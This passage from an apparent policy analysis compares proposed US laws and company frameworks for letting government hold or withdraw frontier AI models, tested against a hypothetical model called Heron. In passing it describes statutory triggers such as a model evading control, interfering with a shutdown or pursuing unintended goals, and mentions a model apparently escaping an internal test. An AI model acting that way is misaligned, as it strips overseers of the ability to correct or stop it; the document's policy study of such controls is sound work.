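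Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later and proposed a stronger government role. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act against a developer in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
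2. Its outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency for lawmakers to choose from. They could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. They could also require it to ask a court for every remedy, with fast lawsuits or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. A temporary order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

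Whether anyone could stop Heron depends on these choices. If the agency may not use its own assessment, it cannot act on the government tester's discovery until the developer or its outside evaluator agrees. If the evaluator confirmed the danger on Thursday night, an agency that could issue temporary orders might hold Heron in time, but one that had to win a lawsuit first probably couldn't. It is also unclear whether the phrase "as deployed" covers Heron, which has not yet reached any outside users. Lawmakers could remove much of the problem by counting a government test as an independent evaluation. Anthropic itself suggests that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones.

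Both companies have a commercial interest in what they propose. OpenAI would get one national standard in place of state laws on frontier safety and a guarantee that CAISI could not keep its products off the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The exemption for smaller developers weakens that accusation, but Anthropic already publishes many of the reports its proposal would require, so the rules would probably burden it less than some rivals.

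Anthropic also gains from limits on official discretion. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, Commerce forced Fable 5 offline, apparently because of a report from Amazon that would not have counted as any of the four violations. These interests don't make either proposal wrong, but they are a reason for lawmakers to look hardest at the clauses that help each company most: OpenAI's automatic release and Anthropic's option of barring the agency from using its own judgement.

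### Emergency orders in the House bills

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Its rules for frontier models stayed close to the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that safety incidents could be reported confidentially. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went beyond existing proposals in Congress by calling for a power to block models.

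Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill dated July 22, reuses the draft's wording on acceptable risk. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to that harm by helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

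Heron seems to qualify, so the secretary could issue a provisional order on Thursday that took effect as soon as the developer received it. The secretary would normally have to hear the developer first, but could skip the hearing by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for it. The secretary would not have to wait for a private auditor to report the danger. But if Heron threatened $300 million in bank thefts and no lives, the bill would give the secretary no power to stop Heron.

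A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer should get a decision within 30 days of its request. To hold Heron longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. Heron could therefore stay on hold for 135 days before the first renewal. Repeated renewals would amount to a refusal, although the secretary must lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.

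Under this bill, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to consider whether the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed, a court might never examine the evidence. The hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and the shutdown of Fable lasted 18 days, so a secretary could repeat either without defending the evidence to a judge. A developer that suspected retaliation would have to make its case at a hearing run by the Commerce Department.

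The developer would still have protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The order must state the criteria for lifting it, and a developer that requests a hearing can see all the information on which the order is based. The secretary must send the order to Congress within three days and cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

The bill would also make these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence.

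The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would not stop Friday's launch. It would let the homeland security secretary act only after an incident outside structured testing, and Heron has had none. Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a broader power to shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

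This is a strong power to withdraw a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day and no end date for an order. It might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, because the bill has an exception for testing. The government could argue that the exception ends when a model escapes, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

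| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a model | Only the developer | An agency, or a court at its request | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary |
| Grounds | None for the government | Four listed violations | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| If officials don't act | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer may release | The model stays available |
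| How long | No government hold | Until the developer corrects the problem; temporary orders need a court's support | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Review | No order to appeal | Fast court review | A hearing, then a court after a final order | A petition, which silence for five days rejects, and an appeals court |

### Testing bills in the Senate

Senators have focused more on making developers submit to tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Hawley and Blumenthal that would require the most powerful models to be tested at the Department of Energy before they reach the market. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the threshold at 10^26 operations and the fine for noncompliance at a minimum of $1 million a day. The bill would in effect hold a model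 until its developer took part in testing, so it is a weaker basis for refusing Heron, whose developer has allowed the test and disputes the result.

A July bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner would not let the government hold a release. According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, it would give the government mandatory access to covered models, but developers would not need approval before release or have to fix the problems testers found. The National Security Agency would send guidance to Heron's developer, which could still launch the model.

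On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. The reviews would give officials evidence about a model, but they would need a separate power to refuse the model. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner used a procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Republican Ted Cruz objected. An objection had also blocked Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act earlier that month, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because one objection is enough, neither defeat shows how a majority would have voted.

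The broadest power appeared in a draft that senators were negotiating in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

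None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse and their supporters must reintroduce them. Warner said in October that he would keep pushing his bill. President Trump could veto any of them, and Lau and colleagues describe his White House as favouring industry self-policing over new regulation.

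### Requiring approval for every model

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 academic proposal modelled partly on drug and aircraft regulation, has a stricter default. The largest AI projects would need a regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, so a model would stay off the market until officials approved it, as in Barland.

If the regulator were still deciding on Thursday, Heron would not launch. But if it had approved Heron on Wednesday, the tester's discovery would come too late to affect that decision, and officials would need a power to suspend the approval. A licensing system therefore also needs emergency orders, which a government can have without licensing.

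Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and responsibility is spread among developers, hosting companies and users. They thought regulators could overcome some of these problems as testing improved. Until then, requiring approval for every large model would delay many harmless ones.

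### Agencies, courts and fixed grounds

An agency can act overnight, but its head may be a politician. The FRONTIER Act requires the commerce secretary to consult a technical official, the under secretary for AI security, but the secretary appoints that official and can act without their agreement. A judge is more independent but usually needs time to understand the evidence. If an agency needed a court's approval to act, Heron would probably launch before the court ruled.

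A better arrangement would let the agency hold a model briefly, then require a court's approval to extend the hold. Federal courts already issue temporary restraining orders, which usually last no more than 14 days if the other side has had no notice. A similar limit would give the agency enough time to stop Friday's launch and repeat the test, and would involve a judge a month earlier than the FRONTIER Act does. The judge could still defer to officials on technical questions while checking that they had evidence and were not punishing the company for something else.

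Fixed grounds make retaliation harder, but they leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. A dangerous model trained with half as much computing power would not be covered unless Congress changed the law. The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible, since officials would update its definitions of covered companies and technology every year. Anthropic proposes that an agency review each year which developers its framework covers, and suggests adding a threshold based on capability.

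Congress could reasonably specify the kinds of harm that justify a hold and let an agency decide which models are capable enough to cause them. Khan notes that officials who revise binding requirements normally have to consult the public and explain each change. This process is slow, but an agency could use it to update a capability test without gaining the power to invent new reasons for refusing a model.

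Legislators also have to decide how the grounds for stopping a release should treat abilities that other models already have. The FRONTIER Act disregards the risk from information that people can find in a similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than a foundation model. Anthropic's defence of Fable, that weaker models could do the same thing, might therefore fail. Another clause counts help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a rival's public model already makes the help available. Congress should clarify whether abilities that other public models already have count towards a model's risk.

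### Testers and new entrants

Private evaluators would do most of the routine checking under both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety practices at least every six months and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and could therefore look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones, particularly when the stakes are high.

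The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct. This may encourage more firms to become verifiers, but it weakens their incentive to be careful. They could still lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

Khan questions whether the United States needs a private evaluation industry. Private evaluators are useful when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner, would not depend on the companies for fees and could use classified information. The government would need to hire people from the same companies, so conflict-of-interest rules would still matter. Private evaluators seem adequate for regular checks, but officials should run their own tests before refusing a model, because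 a developer deserves an answer from the body that is blocking its release.

Any of this may be expensive for a new developer. Khan compares audits and evaluations before release to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier. The FRONTIER Act reduces the burden on smaller developers by requiring a verifier only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years. A start-up that had spent $3 billion but earned nothing would still have to publish a transparency report when it released a frontier model, and the secretary could issue an emergency order against it.

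That is a sensible division, because a small company can build a model as dangerous as a large one's. The AI Kill Switch Act is too narrow because it covers only companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology. If Heron's developer were a start-up without customers, the homeland security secretary could do nothing even after a disaster, unless officials had already changed the definition of which companies are covered.

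### Building capacity first

Supporters of "radical optionality" would postpone the choice between these designs. Under their proposal, governments would invest heavily now in expertise, information and the ability to act, so that they could respond quickly later without committing to rules that may soon be out of date. OpenAI's blueprint would similarly make evaluations mandatory only after CAISI was ready for them.

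There is a good case for this order, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even legal definitions can take years. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. An office that had to approve models before it could test them well would fail as Permitland's or Barland's did.

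Until the office is ready, safety depends on the developers. In late September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, which shows that a company can hold back its own model. But Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Joint restraint also carries legal risk. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, four subscribers accused them, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of breaking antitrust law by coordinating. A statutory hold would not depend on an agreement among competitors.

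In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws. Voluntary access also limits testing capacity, because testers cannot learn to evaluate frontier models if developers decide which ones they see.

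Congress could start with mandatory access, as in Warner's July bill, and a short emergency hold for the gravest dangers. It could wait to grant any wider power to refuse models until testers' error rates were on record. The FRONTIER Act gets part of this order wrong because its emergency power would apply immediately, but the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published relevant methods. A deadline for publishing those methods would make it harder to hold a model on suspicion alone.

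The same bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. The ban would take effect immediately, but the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If courts read the ban to cover existing state laws, some state duties would end before their federal replacements began. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
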